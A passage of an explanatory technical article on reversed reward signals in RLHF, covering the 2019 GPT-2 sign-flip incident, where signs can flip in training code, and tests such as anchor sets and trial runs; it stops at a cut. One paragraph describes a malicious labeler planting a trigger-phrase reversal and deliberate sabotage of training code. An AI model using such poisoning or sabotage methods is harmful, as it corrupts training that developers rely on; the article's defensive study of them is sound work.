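# Safeguards against reversed reward-model training in reinforcement learning from human feedback

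## How human preferences become a training signal, and the GPT-2 error of 2019

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to assign numerical scores that predict their choices, and an optimiser then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful tone or a good summary, but people can tell which output is better. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names Claude, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Nemotron among the later models that used it.

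RLHF works only if a higher score means "people preferred this" at every step from the label to the change in the model's weights. If a sign is flipped at any step, the optimiser pushes the model just as strongly towards what people rejected. This happened at OpenAI in 2019, in one of the first experiments that applied RLHF to a language model.

### From choices to a score

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes that experiment. The researchers started with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and trained it on four tasks: continuing a book excerpt in a positive and happy style, continuing one in a vividly descriptive style, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles. For each prompt, the model produced four outputs, and a labeler hired through the company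 Scale AI picked the best. The two style tasks needed about 5,000 choices each, and the main summarisation models used 60,000.

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate outputs out of ten, then switched to asking them to choose between outputs. Good labelers used the rating scale differently from one another, their ratings drifted as the model's outputs changed, and when most ratings were 7 or 8, careless labelers could pass the quality filter. Choices are noisy too. On the sentiment task, two of the researchers picked the same output out of four about 62% of the time, and two labelers did so only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A reward model therefore always learns from labels that partly contradict each other, so a single label that seems wrong isn't evidence of a fault.

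The reward model, written r, is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an output y to a prompt x. Training fits it to the choices. It turns the four scores into probabilities, and the probability of the output that the labeler picked, y_b, is

e^r(x, y_b) ÷ (the sum of e^r(x, y_i) over all four outputs).

The loss, which training minimises, is minus the logarithm of this probability. Ziegler and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, and minimising that version would lower the score of the chosen output. Labelers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness, so the omission is almost certainly just a misprint.

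Most later work shows people two outputs instead of four. The result is a preference pair: two outputs for one prompt, with a label saying which one the person preferred. The loss then simplifies to

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Lambert derives it from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests in which the chance that one side wins depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths. Here σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would choose as the labeler did.

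The loss is 0.69 if the reward model gives both outputs the same score, 0.13 if it scores the chosen output 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen output 2 points lower. Each training step therefore raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a single score cannot be used to judge whether an output is good. If someone swaps the words "chosen" and "rejected" in the data, the same formula runs with no error message and produces a reward model with the opposite ranking.

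### From a score to a trained policy

The next stage trains the language model itself, which in this role has the name policy and the symbol π. It begins as an exact copy of a reference model, ρ, which stays frozen throughout. Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy to maximise not the bare score but

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

Here x is the prompt, y is the policy's output, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy produces y in response to x, and ρ(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model. The positive number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The logarithm is zero when both models give y the same probability, and it grows as the policy makes y more likely than the reference model does. Its average over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure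 of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

The penalty is weaker than it looks. For news summaries, β was 0.1, and the reward model was rescaled so that its scores on the reference model's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1. If training makes an output 22,000 times likelier than it was under the reference model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 10, so the deduction is about 1, or one standard deviation of reward. For the style tasks, β was adjusted during training, rising when the divergence was above a target and falling when it was below.

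The penalty keeps some variety in the outputs and keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, where its scores are still meaningful. In the style tasks, where labelers judged only style, the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test that used an automatic sentiment classifier in place of human labelers, the policy trained without the penalty wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier scored highly although no reader would.

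For a known reward there is an exact answer to what the best possible policy looks like:

π_opt(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two outputs whose scores are one point apart, the odds between them become about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. Real training runs fall short of this (the paper's own runs left a clear gap), but the formula explains why a reversal is so much worse than a badly tuned reward. Small differences in score produce enormous differences in behaviour, and reversing the sign makes those differences favour the lowest-scoring outputs.

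The policy writes a batch of outputs, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each run used 2 million outputs, compared with 5,000 human choices. The reward model therefore produced 400 scores for every human choice, and no person reads most of the text used in training.

### Labels collected once or throughout

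Ziegler and colleagues gathered their labels in two ways. In the offline version, people compared outputs of the reference model, and they trained the reward model on that fixed set of labels. In the online version, people kept comparing fresh outputs from the policy as it trained. The system retrained the reward model 19 more times during this process and paused the policy whenever labeling fell behind schedule. This was meant to keep the reward model competent on text that the original GPT-2 would never have written.

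Collecting labels online, while the policy trained, made no difference that labelers could detect on the style tasks. For Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the online version in 64% of comparisons according to the paper's results table, or 71% according to its introduction. Online collection was also fragile, because labeling, reward-model training and policy training were interleaved and a bug in any of them broke the whole system. The paper recommends a compromise in which people label a large batch of data, the policy trains against a frozen reward model, and the cycle repeats.

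The choice between offline and online labels matters for reversals because it determines whether labelers see the policy's outputs during training. With offline labels, nobody has to look at those outputs before the run ends. With online labels, people see them during the run but are asked only which of four is best, so they have to pick one even if all four are terrible.

### The reversed run

Ziegler and colleagues describe the error in one paragraph near the end of the paper. Someone refactored the code (reorganised it without meaning to change what it did) and flipped the sign of the reward. They note that this normally leaves a model writing gibberish. In this run, the sign of the KL penalty had also flipped, so the policy was optimised for negative sentiment while still being kept close to natural language.

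For the sentiment task, the researchers had instructed labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as "strongly negative" and never to choose it, even if its attitude was positive. The reward model therefore ranked explicit text lowest, and when the ranking was reversed, that text came out highest. The policy soon wrote nothing but explicit text, even when the prompt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They later suggested that labelers should have had a way to stop the run.

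OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post the same authors published with the paper, tells the story in almost the same words. Neither account gives the date or length of the run, the faulty lines of code or a sample of the output. Neither says how the team fixed the bug or whether it added a check against its return. The model was presumably the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 of the main experiments, but the team also worked with a 124-million-parameter version and does not say which one this was. According to these accounts, the instructions told people to give such text "very low ratings", which fits the early period of marks out of ten better than the later choice among four. The error may therefore belong to that earlier stage, though this is a guess from one phrase.

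Retellings have added details. In *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (Writer, 2024), the script of a popular video, a researcher makes a typo and flips "a single minus sign". The original paper mentions only a refactor and two flipped signs.

This one-paragraph account is very weak evidence of how often reversals happen, because it covers a single case, reported by the researchers who made the mistake. The damage was also slight, since the policy wrote continuations of only 24 tokens (word fragments) and the researchers caught the fault before putting the model to any use. But the case shows that a training run with a sign error can still produce fluent text, rather than the obvious noise one might expect. The text was exactly the kind that labelers had been told to mark lowest, and the paper describes it as "maximally bad output".

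### How training has changed since

The 2019 recipe is no longer the whole of how developers refine a language model after its first training on web text. Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training" today. One alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model. Write h(y) for log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ), the same log-ratio as in the KL penalty. DPO then trains the policy directly on preference pairs with

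loss = −log σ( β h(chosen) − β h(rejected) ).

This is the reward-model loss above with β h(y) in place of the score. The order of "chosen" and "rejected" matters as much as before, although there is no longer a reward to negate.

A language model can also replace the human labeler, often using a rubric, a written list of criteria for the prompt. In *RubricArmor* (2026), for instance, a model marks each criterion as passed or failed, and the reward is the fraction passed. Such schemes extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they depend heavily on the quality of the judging model. Some rubrics also give common mistakes negative weights, which adds another sign that developers must set correctly. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer is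 correct or the code passes its unit tests. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that this approach is limited to tasks with a clear right answer.

The last stage of the recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable rewards with reward models trained on preferences. Lambert reports that companies still regard human preference data as a major technical advantage. A checkable reward makes a reversal easier to catch, since anyone can see that a wrong answer has scored 1. A reversal is still possible, because an optimiser follows the sign of the reward however that reward is produced.

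Hardware faults and deliberate sabotage can also reverse the training signal. A computer stores the sign of a number in a single bit, which a faulty chip or memory cell can flip without any change to the code. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a malicious labeler who prefers harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, planting a reversal that stays hidden until someone uses the phrase. They considered it unclear how feasible such an attack would be. Someone with access to the training code could deliberately make the same sign change that the 2019 refactor introduced by accident.

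## What a reversal is and where it can happen

A reversal is any error, whatever its cause, that makes training favour what the human labels disfavoured. It is complete if it affects every case and partial if it affects only some, such as medical questions or labels from after a certain date.

Two related problems do not count as reversals. If labelers prefer flattery and the policy learns to flatter, training has followed the labels, even if those labels were undesirable. If the policy produces odd text that the reward model overrates, the scores are wrong for that text, but for ordinary text, better responses still score higher than worse ones.

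### Eight places where a sign can flip

Training makes a loss smaller and a reward larger, so the two differ only in sign. Both are plain numbers, and a program that confuses them still runs without an error message. Lambert warns in his lecture slides that the hardest bugs in this kind of training are silent implementation mistakes, not errors in the mathematics. His examples are wrong masking, stale caches and mismatched array shapes, but a wrong sign is the same kind of mistake.

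On the way from the label to the policy's weights, there are eight places to look:

1. The meaning of the label. A data file stores each choice as 0 or 1. One program writes 1 for "the first output was better" and another reads it as "the second output was better". Ratings can go wrong in the same way if one team's best mark is another team's worst.
2. The reward model's loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). A programmer can drop the minus sign at the front or write the subtraction backwards. These are different errors with different symptoms.
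3. The reward model's optimiser. Ziegler and colleagues used Adam, which keeps a running average of the loss's slope for each weight, divides it by a measure of the slope's recent size and subtracts the result from the weight. The divisor is always positive, so the direction depends on the subtraction alone. PyTorch, the most common training library, has a "maximize" setting that turns it into an addition.
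4. The reward model's output. A function may return a loss, or a "badness" score, to a program that expects a reward.
5. Normalisation. OpenAI's 2019 code brings the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 by multiplying each by a gain and adding a bias. If the raw scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias −1.5, and a raw score of 7 becomes 2. With a gain of −0.5 and a bias of 1.5, the mean is still 0 and the variance still 1, but the 7 becomes −2. Checking the mean and variance would therefore reveal nothing.
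6. The KL penalty. Developers subtract it if they build it into the reward and add it if they build it into the loss, so anyone who moves the code from one place to the other must also change the sign. The coefficient β can have the wrong sign too. In verl, an open-source training framework, the function that sets up the penalty's controller checks that the adaptation period is positive, but it has no such check for the coefficient.
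7. The advantage. PPO does not use the reward directly. A further network predicts the reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction. An output that earns 3 when the prediction was 2 has an advantage of +1, and training makes it more likely. If a programmer subtracts the wrong way round, the advantage is −1 and training makes the same output less likely.
8. The policy's loss and optimiser. The basic method multiplies each advantage by the logarithm of the output's probability and makes the product larger. Standard software makes things smaller, so programmers put a minus sign in front, which they can forget or add twice. The "maximize" setting exists here as well.

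For DPO, the list shrinks to the labels, the loss, the sign of β and the optimiser.

Published formulas are an unreliable guide to these signs. The minus sign missing from Ziegler and colleagues' reward-model loss is also missing from a 2020 follow-up paper by Stiennon and colleagues, as posters on a course forum noticed in a thread titled *Is it a typo in the loss function of Reward model*. The code determines which way the reward model trains, and there is fairly good indirect evidence that OpenAI's released code had the correct sign. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close study of that code, describes running it and writing a new version whose learning curves nearly matched the original's on the style tasks. The study records details as small as a repeated random seed and a difference in how two libraries place one constant in Adam, so it is unlikely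 to have missed a reward model that learned backwards.

The same study also contains a sign error. It defines the per-token KL term as the trained model's log-probability minus the reference model's, but prints the reward as β times that term plus the score. In its worked example, training made the last token more likely, and the difference is 0.6351. The printed formula therefore adds 0.6351β to the reward when it should subtract it. Since the study's program matched OpenAI's results, the mistake is presumably only in the explanation.

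### Why two errors can hide each other

Two reversals on the same path cancel. If a data file has "chosen" and "rejected" swapped, the reward model learns the opposite ranking, but the policy still trains correctly if a later line of code negates the reward model's scores. Training is reversed only when the number of wrong signs between the label and the policy's weights is odd.

This means that a system can behave well even when some of its signs are wrong. Labelers' clear preference for the tuned GPT-2 models shows only that the released system had an even number of sign errors, most likely zero. Correcting a single error can also cause a reversal. If a programmer fixes the swapped labels in the example above without knowing about the later negation, the fix reverses a system that had been working. I expect refactoring to be a common cause of this kind of error, because people who tidy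 code often change one of two signs that only made sense together.

The score and the KL penalty are computed separately. OpenAI's 2019 code then combines them into a single list of per-token rewards by subtracting the penalty at every token and adding the score at the last one. A sign error before this step reverses only one of them, while a sign error after it reverses both, and the results are very different.

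### A worked example

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt, one pleasant, one dull and one vile, and β is 0.5. The best possible policy gives each answer with probability proportional to ρ · e^(r/β). Reversing only r makes the probability proportional to ρ · e^(−r/β).

| Answer | ρ | r | Intended training | r reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 0.50 | +1 | 88% | 0.2% |
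| Dull | 0.49 | 0 | 12% | 1.6% |
| Vile | 0.01 | −4 | 0.00008% | 98% |

Reversed training makes the vile answer the most likely one, even though the reference model gave it a probability of only 1%. Its score is 4 points below the dull answer's. With intended training, that gap multiplies its odds relative to the dull answer by e^(−8), or about 1/3,000, but with reversed training it multiplies them by about 3,000. A reversal therefore most strongly promotes the answers that labelers rejected most firmly.

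A fourth answer, a string of gibberish with ρ = 10^−30 and r = −1, would stay at practically zero probability in both columns. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model even in the reversed run, and no score in the example is large enough to make up for so small a starting probability.

If an error instead negates the whole of R, including the penalty, training maximises −r + β log(π/ρ), so the penalty for leaving the reference model becomes a bonus. The formula for the best policy no longer applies. The bonus is largest when the policy puts all its probability on a single answer that was rare under the reference model, so the best policy always gives the answer with the highest value of −r − β log ρ. That value is −0.7 for the pleasant answer, 0.4 for the dull one, 6.3 for the vile one and 35.5 for the gibberish.

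The exact figure of 10^−30 hardly matters, because any answer with a score of −1 would beat the vile one if its probability under the reference model were below about 1 in 40,000. Real gibberish is far less likely than that. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible strings of 24 tokens, with an average probability of about 10^−113.

Reversing the penalty alone has the same effect: gibberish scores 33.5 and the pleasant answer scores 1.3. The automatic adjustment of β in the style tasks would have made this worse, since it could raise β by up to 2% per batch. With the sign reversed, a larger β means a larger bonus for drifting, so β would keep rising, doubling about every 35 batches in a run of nearly 2,000 batches.

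Such errors break learning without producing the opposite of what people wanted. Another example is a reversed optimiser on the network that predicts the reward. Its predictions diverge, the advantages stop reflecting the quality of the outputs, and the policy learns little that is useful. Developers lose a training run, but they can hardly mistake the result for a working model.

### Why the GPT-2 text stayed fluent

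The example helps explain why the text in the 2019 account stayed fluent even though the bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. If both terms of R had ended up reversed, the best policy would have produced gibberish.

The likeliest explanation is that "the reward" in their account means the whole of R. This is a reconstruction from a few sentences, not from the faulty code. On this reading, the refactor put a minus sign in front of R and also changed the sign of the penalty inside it:

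−( r + β log(π/ρ) ) = −r − β log(π/ρ).

The score's sign is flipped once and the penalty's twice, so the penalty keeps its correct sign. The policy therefore seeks the lowest scores while staying close to ordinary text, as in the right-hand column of the table. This reading also explains the remark that flipping the reward usually gives incoherent text, which is true when all of R is negated. Negating only r would have produced the same fluent output, but there would have been no second flip to report.

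The 2019 code needed two wrong signs to produce fluent text of the worst kind because it built the KL penalty into the reward. Many later systems do not. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes designs that put the KL term in the reward from designs that add it to the policy's loss as a separate term. In the second kind, reversing the reward or the advantage leaves the penalty intact, so a single error is enough to produce such text. Only an error further on, such as a reversed optimiser for the policy, would reverse both. DPO has the same weakness because its loss has closeness to the reference model built in, so swapped labels alone produce the same result.

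According to *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, the training code open-instruct now applies a fixed β of 0.05 directly in the loss, and many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term at all. Without a KL term, nothing in the reward keeps a reversed policy's text fluent, although a policy that starts out fluent may stay so for a while. Reversing a checkable reward would probably lead to unremarkable wrong answers. Almost any string of characters is a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, so a policy rewarded for wrong answers can score well without producing fluent or especially harmful text.

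### Swapped labels and a reversed optimiser

A reversed update is a training step that moves the reward model's scores in the opposite direction to the human judgment it is based on. Swapped labels and a reversed optimiser both cause such updates, and either can leave the output the human chose scoring below the one they rejected. The two faults differ in how they produce this result and in what a developer sees during training.

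In a simplified model of training, each update directly adjusts the score gap, r_chosen − r_rejected, for one preference pair. A step is the largest change the pair can cause in one update. If the reward model already ranks the pair correctly, with a gap of 2, training without a reversal would widen the gap by 1 − σ(2), or about 0.12, of a step.

A reversed optimiser climbs the correct loss instead of descending it. The slope is the same as in correct training, so a gap of 2 between the chosen and rejected rewards shrinks by 0.12 of a step. With swapped labels, the optimiser still descends, but on the wrong loss, −log σ(r_rejected − r_chosen). Under that loss the reward model's ranking of the pair is badly wrong, so the gap shrinks by σ(2), or 0.88 of a step.

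| True score gap | Reversed optimiser: downward move | Reversed optimiser: logged loss | Swapped labels: downward move | Swapped labels: logged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 2.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

If a full step is a tenth of a point, the reversed optimiser needs about 84 updates to bring the gap from 2 to 0 and another 29 to reach −2. Swapped labels take about 29 updates and then 84. Beyond −2, the reversed optimiser keeps lowering the gap by close to a full step per update, while swapped labels lower it by less and less. Adam would remove much of the difference in speed, because it divides each update by the slope's recent size, but the logged losses would still move in opposite directions.

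Of the two errors at the second place in the list, dropping the minus sign from the loss has the same effect as reversing the optimiser, and writing the subtraction backwards has the same effect as swapping the labels.

The cases also differ when labelers disagree. Suppose that 80% of people prefer output A to output B. Healthy training settles at a score gap of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, in favour of A, and training on swapped labels settles at the same gap in favour of B. A reversed optimiser never settles, because it pushes the gap away from the correct value in whichever direction it already deviates. A new reward model that scores both outputs about equally moves towards B, while one that already scores A 2 points above B, more than the labels justify, moves further towards A. Because a reversed optimiser can leave some rankings intact and exaggerate them, negating the scores afterwards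 would not restore a healthy reward model, as it would after training on swapped pairs.

A developer can detect a reversed optimiser from the training logs, but not swapped labels. Ai2's *reward modeling*, a documentation page for the Allen Institute for AI's training code, lists what the code records while a reward model trains: its accuracy, its loss, and the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs. With a reversed optimiser, the loss soon rises, accuracy drops below one half, and rejected outputs score higher than chosen ones. With swapped labels, these figures all look normal because the program calculates them from the same swapped labels. Testing on held-out data doesn't help if it has the same swap. The developer can find the error only by comparing the scores with a judgment from outside the faulty data.

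### Partial reversals

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) list incorrect and ambiguous preference pairs among the main obstacles to training a good reward model. Wrong labels scattered at random weaken the signal, but they reverse it only if they make up more than half of the labels. In the example with 80% agreement, randomly swapping a fifth of the labels lowers the apparent agreement to 68% and the gap from 1.4 to about 0.75.

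The same number of wrong labels has a quite different effect if they all concern one subject. Suppose a contractor delivers the medical comparisons in a file with two columns swapped. The reward model can tell from the prompt that a question is medical, so it can learn the opposite ranking there and the right ranking everywhere else. This barely changes average agreement. If a reward model agrees with people on 70% of pairs, and a reversal affects the 2% of pairs that are medical, overall agreement falls only to 69.2%. Two partial reversals cancel only on the cases they share, so an even number of reversals offers no protection here either.

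A reversal can also affect only one part of a reward. In the 2019 style tasks, the code replaced the score with −1 for any continuation that lacked a full stop in the right place. If a programmer negated the scores before this replacement, such a continuation would still receive −1, but if the negation came afterwards, it would receive +1. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company reported that they had deliberately inverted the toxicity score in their molecule-generating software, and that within hours it had proposed many highly toxic compounds. The rest of the training target was unchanged, and the software could still design molecules well.

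Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, has described a partial reversal that begins after launch, when many systems keep learning from new data. In his example, a programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false flag in a database but doesn't update every program that reads it. From then on, the learning system works against the measure it was supposed to improve.

In RLHF, a flag might record whether the first of two outputs was the better one. Suppose the labeling website changes so that "true" means the second was better, while the training program, unchanged since it passed its tests, still uses the old meaning. Old records remain correct, but every new record is reversed. How fast the damage appears depends on how the system uses its records. OpenAI's online system of 2019 retrained its reward model from scratch on all the labels collected so far. In a system like that, the scores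 would first become less decisive, and the ranking would reverse only once new records outnumbered old ones on similar prompts. The ranking would reverse much sooner in a system that learns only from the latest records.

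## Testing the sign against trusted examples

One way to catch a reversal is to test the reward model on a few pairs of responses whose correct ranking nobody disputes. Checking the preference data for internal consistency is no substitute, because it cannot reveal a complete reversal. The proof is short.

### Why the data cannot reveal their own direction

The likelihood of a set of labels is the probability that the reward model gives to all of them together. For preference pairs, it is the product of σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over every pair. Suppose someone swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in every pair and also multiplies all the reward model's scores by −1. The output now marked as chosen has the score −r_rejected, and the one now marked as rejected has −r_chosen. The new gap is

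(−r_rejected) − (−r_chosen) = r_chosen − r_rejected,

which is the same as the old one. If the scores were 3 and 1, the gap was 2 and the label had a probability of 0.88. After both changes the scores are −1 and −3, the gap is still 2 and the probability is still 0.88. This holds for every pair, so the likelihood doesn't change.

A reward model can learn reversed preferences as easily as correct ones, because its final layer turns its internal state into one number, and reversing the signs in that layer negates every score. Loss and accuracy therefore look normal on swapped labels. Agreement between labelers also looks normal. Checking for circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) doesn't help, because reversing every preference in a cycle produces another cycle.

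Consistency checks can help detect partial reversals. If people labeled the same pairs in March and in April, and someone swapped the labels in only the April file, agreement between the two months might drop from 70% to 30%. The developer would know that one file was reversed, but not which one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result of the same kind. They considered an observer who knows everything a person would do in every situation and wants to work out what the person is after. They split behaviour into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes all the person's skill and biases. They then defined the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

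(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

A person who competently pursues R behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite of R and is perfectly incompetent at getting it. For example, someone who keeps winning at chess may want to win and play well, or want to lose and be very bad at losing.

The second explanation is nearly as simple as the first, however contrived it may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two negations, so the two explanations have nearly the same length in any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which no amount of observation can supply.

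The ambiguity in RLHF is much smaller than in Armstrong and Mindermann's general case, where some planner can reconcile any behaviour with any reward function. The Bradley–Terry model already fixes how choices depend on scores, apart from the direction. Developers set the direction when they write "click the better answer" on the labeling page and trust labelers to do so. If a program later reads the click as a mark against the answer, nothing in the record of clicks can correct the mistake.

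### Anchor sets and their statistics

A developer can check the reward model's sign with an anchor set, a small, separately stored set of preference pairs in which the better output is beyond dispute. One pair might contain a correct sum and a wrong one, and another a polite reply and an insult. The developer scores both outputs in each pair with the reward model and counts how often the better one scores higher.

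The answer key must not pass through the code that reads the training labels. If that code swaps 0 and 1, it would swap them in the key as well, and a reversed model would pass the test. A key written in words ("the reply that gives 12 is better") and read by a separate program avoids this. The better output also should not be the longer one in every pair, because a reward model that has learned only to reward length would then get every pair right.

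Suppose that a healthy reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly. Once reversed, it ranks 30% correctly. If the developer accepts any model that gets more than half the anchor pairs right, the chance of missing a reversal is the chance that a model with 30% accuracy gets lucky. The binomial formula gives it: for n pairs, add up

C(n, k) · 0.3^k · 0.7^(n−k)

for every k above n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n.

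| Anchor pairs | Healthy accuracy | Reversed accuracy | Chance of missing the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70% | 30% | 1.7%, or 1 in 57 |
| 100 | 70% | 30% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 25 | 95% | 5% | 1 in 28 billion |

The last row is the most useful. An accuracy of 70% is plausible for ordinary pairs, on which people often disagree, but a good reward model should do much better on pairs chosen because they are easy. Choosing clearer pairs therefore helps far more than adding more pairs. The figures assume that the model's mistakes are independent, so 25 versions of one question provide little more evidence than one.

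The exact number of correct answers is more informative than a pass or a fail. In the 70% case, each correct answer multiplies the odds of a healthy model over a reversed one by 7/3, and each wrong answer divides them by 7/3. Getting 18 right and 7 wrong therefore multiplies the odds by (7/3)^11, or about 11,000. A result near one half fits neither case and needs a separate explanation.

Random anchor pairs are nearly useless for detecting a small partial reversal. Suppose the reversal affects 1% of subjects and the developer draws 100 pairs at random. The chance that none of them concerns an affected subject is 0.99^100, or 37%. Even if one or two do, the developer will see only one or two mistakes beyond the thirty or so that a healthy model makes anyway. The reversal lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, while the standard error of a 100-pair test is about 4.6 points. Detecting a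 drop that small at three standard errors would take almost 120,000 pairs.

Testing each subject separately takes far fewer pairs. With 100 subjects and 25 pairs for each, the set has 2,500 pairs, and a reversed subject has the same 1.7% chance of going undetected as a reversed model had before. About two subjects that aren't reversed would fail by chance, and the developer could retest those with fresh pairs. However, this method finds only reversals that match the way the developer divided the set. If the reversal depends on the date of the label, the language of the prompt or a secret trigger phrase, a set sorted by subject may miss it completely.

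### Testing the whole path

A reward model that passes the anchor test has the right sign at its output. Of the eight places where a sign can flip, normalisation, the KL penalty, the advantage and the policy's own loss and optimiser all come later, so the policy could still train backwards. The test can also fail when the policy trains correctly, if a later line of code negates the scores of a reversed reward model.

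The developer can also test the policy in a short trial run before the real one. This involves training a copy of the policy for a few batches with the real code and settings, then checking whether it has shifted towards the better anchor outputs. A convenient measure is the logarithm of π(better)/π(worse), averaged over the anchor pairs. The reward model's scores can't replace this check because, if the reward model is reversed, they rise during the reversed run too.

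In a simplified model, each update multiplies the probability of an output by e^(ηA), where A is its advantage and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the predicted reward is the same for both outputs in a pair, it cancels, and one update changes the pair's anchor score by

η · (r_better − r_worse).

In the earlier example, the pleasant answer scores +1 and the vile one −4. If η is 0.1, each update multiplies the odds of the pleasant answer against the vile one by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After ten updates, the odds have risen about 150-fold, or fallen by the same factor if training is reversed, so even a very short trial shows clearly whether the sign is correct.

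Real updates are noisier, partly because a policy rarely generates the anchor outputs on its own. The developer can put those outputs directly into the training batch, as if the policy had just produced them. PPO limits how far each update can move a probability, but it doesn't change the direction. Ten batches would have been about half a percent of one of OpenAI's 2019 style runs. Such a test would very probably have detected that year's reversal if it had included a few anchor pairs that compared a cheerful continuation with an explicit one.

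The trial hardly tests the sign of the KL penalty, because the penalty is zero while the policy still equals the reference model. Testing that sign requires a second trial, in which the developer starts from a policy that has already drifted from the reference model, sets every reward to zero and checks that the divergence shrinks.

A trial run is also weak evidence of where a long run will end. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested forecasts of how RLHF responds to small edits of the reward model. It reports that the forecast ranking of deliberately constructed edits held for the first 30 training steps but had reversed by step 200, although real upgrades of the reward model kept their order. Monitoring the full run is therefore a separate safeguard.

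### Types and unit tests

Programmers can easily catch some sign errors before any model trains by giving rewards and losses distinct types, which mark what kind of quantity a number is, rather than storing both as plain numbers. Passing a Loss to a function that expects a Reward then causes an error, and the only way to convert one to the other is a single function that changes the sign. Similarly, the labels "first_better" and "second_better" are harder to misread than 0 and 1.

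Type checking catches a badness score passed where the program requires a reward, but it misses errors that stay within one type. For example, a normaliser with a gain of −0.5 reverses the sign but still takes a Reward and returns a Reward, and a subtraction written backwards still produces a value of the right type.

Unit tests, which run one small part of a program on inputs with known answers, can cover these cases:

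- With chosen and rejected scores of 2 and 0, the reward model's loss must be 0.13, and with the scores exchanged it must be 2.13.
- After normalisation, a raw score of 7 must still rank above a raw score of 3.
- A reward of 3 against a prediction of 2 must give an advantage of +1.
- If the policy makes a token more likely than the reference model does, the KL term must lower the reward.
- One optimiser step on the loss w², starting from w = 1, must bring w closer to zero.

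*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, reports that if a reward function returns nothing, the training software silently counts the result as 0. It recommends checking that every reward is a number and stopping the program if one is missing. In a system that gives bad outputs −1, a silent 0 is a small, partial reversal, because an output that crashes the scorer gets a higher reward than one that is merely bad.

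Unit tests are limited because a programmer must write the expected answers. A programmer who has misunderstood a convention, or copied a published formula with its minus sign missing, will write a test that the faulty code passes. An end-to-end trial doesn't depend on these intermediate conventions, only on which anchor output is better.

### Testing each batch of labels

Labels can also reverse long after the code has passed its tests, for instance when a website changes the meaning of a flag. Developers can guard against this by mixing anchor pairs into every labeling batch without telling the labelers which pairs are anchors. The anchors go through the same web page, contractor and file format as everything else. If labelers usually get 95% of the anchors right, a reversed batch will come back with about 5% right. Including 25 anchors in a batch of 5,000 adds only 0.5% to the work. Separate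 anchors for each contractor and each subject also let the developer find a reversal that affects only part of the batch.

This test requires time between receiving labels and using them. In OpenAI's 2019 online system, a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy had written the text. The researchers found quality control hard at that speed, and they often discovered a decline in data quality only after a run had ended. This was one reason they preferred to collect labels in large batches. They also noted that human data will always be scarce enough that retraining the reward model from scratch takes little compute. A developer can therefore hold a batch back until it passes the test and, if a fault is found later, discard the batch and retrain without it.

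A batch test checks only the labels as they are when it runs. A program that misreads them later can still reverse them. The method also relies on nobody tampering with the anchor set.

### A failed test is not always a reversal

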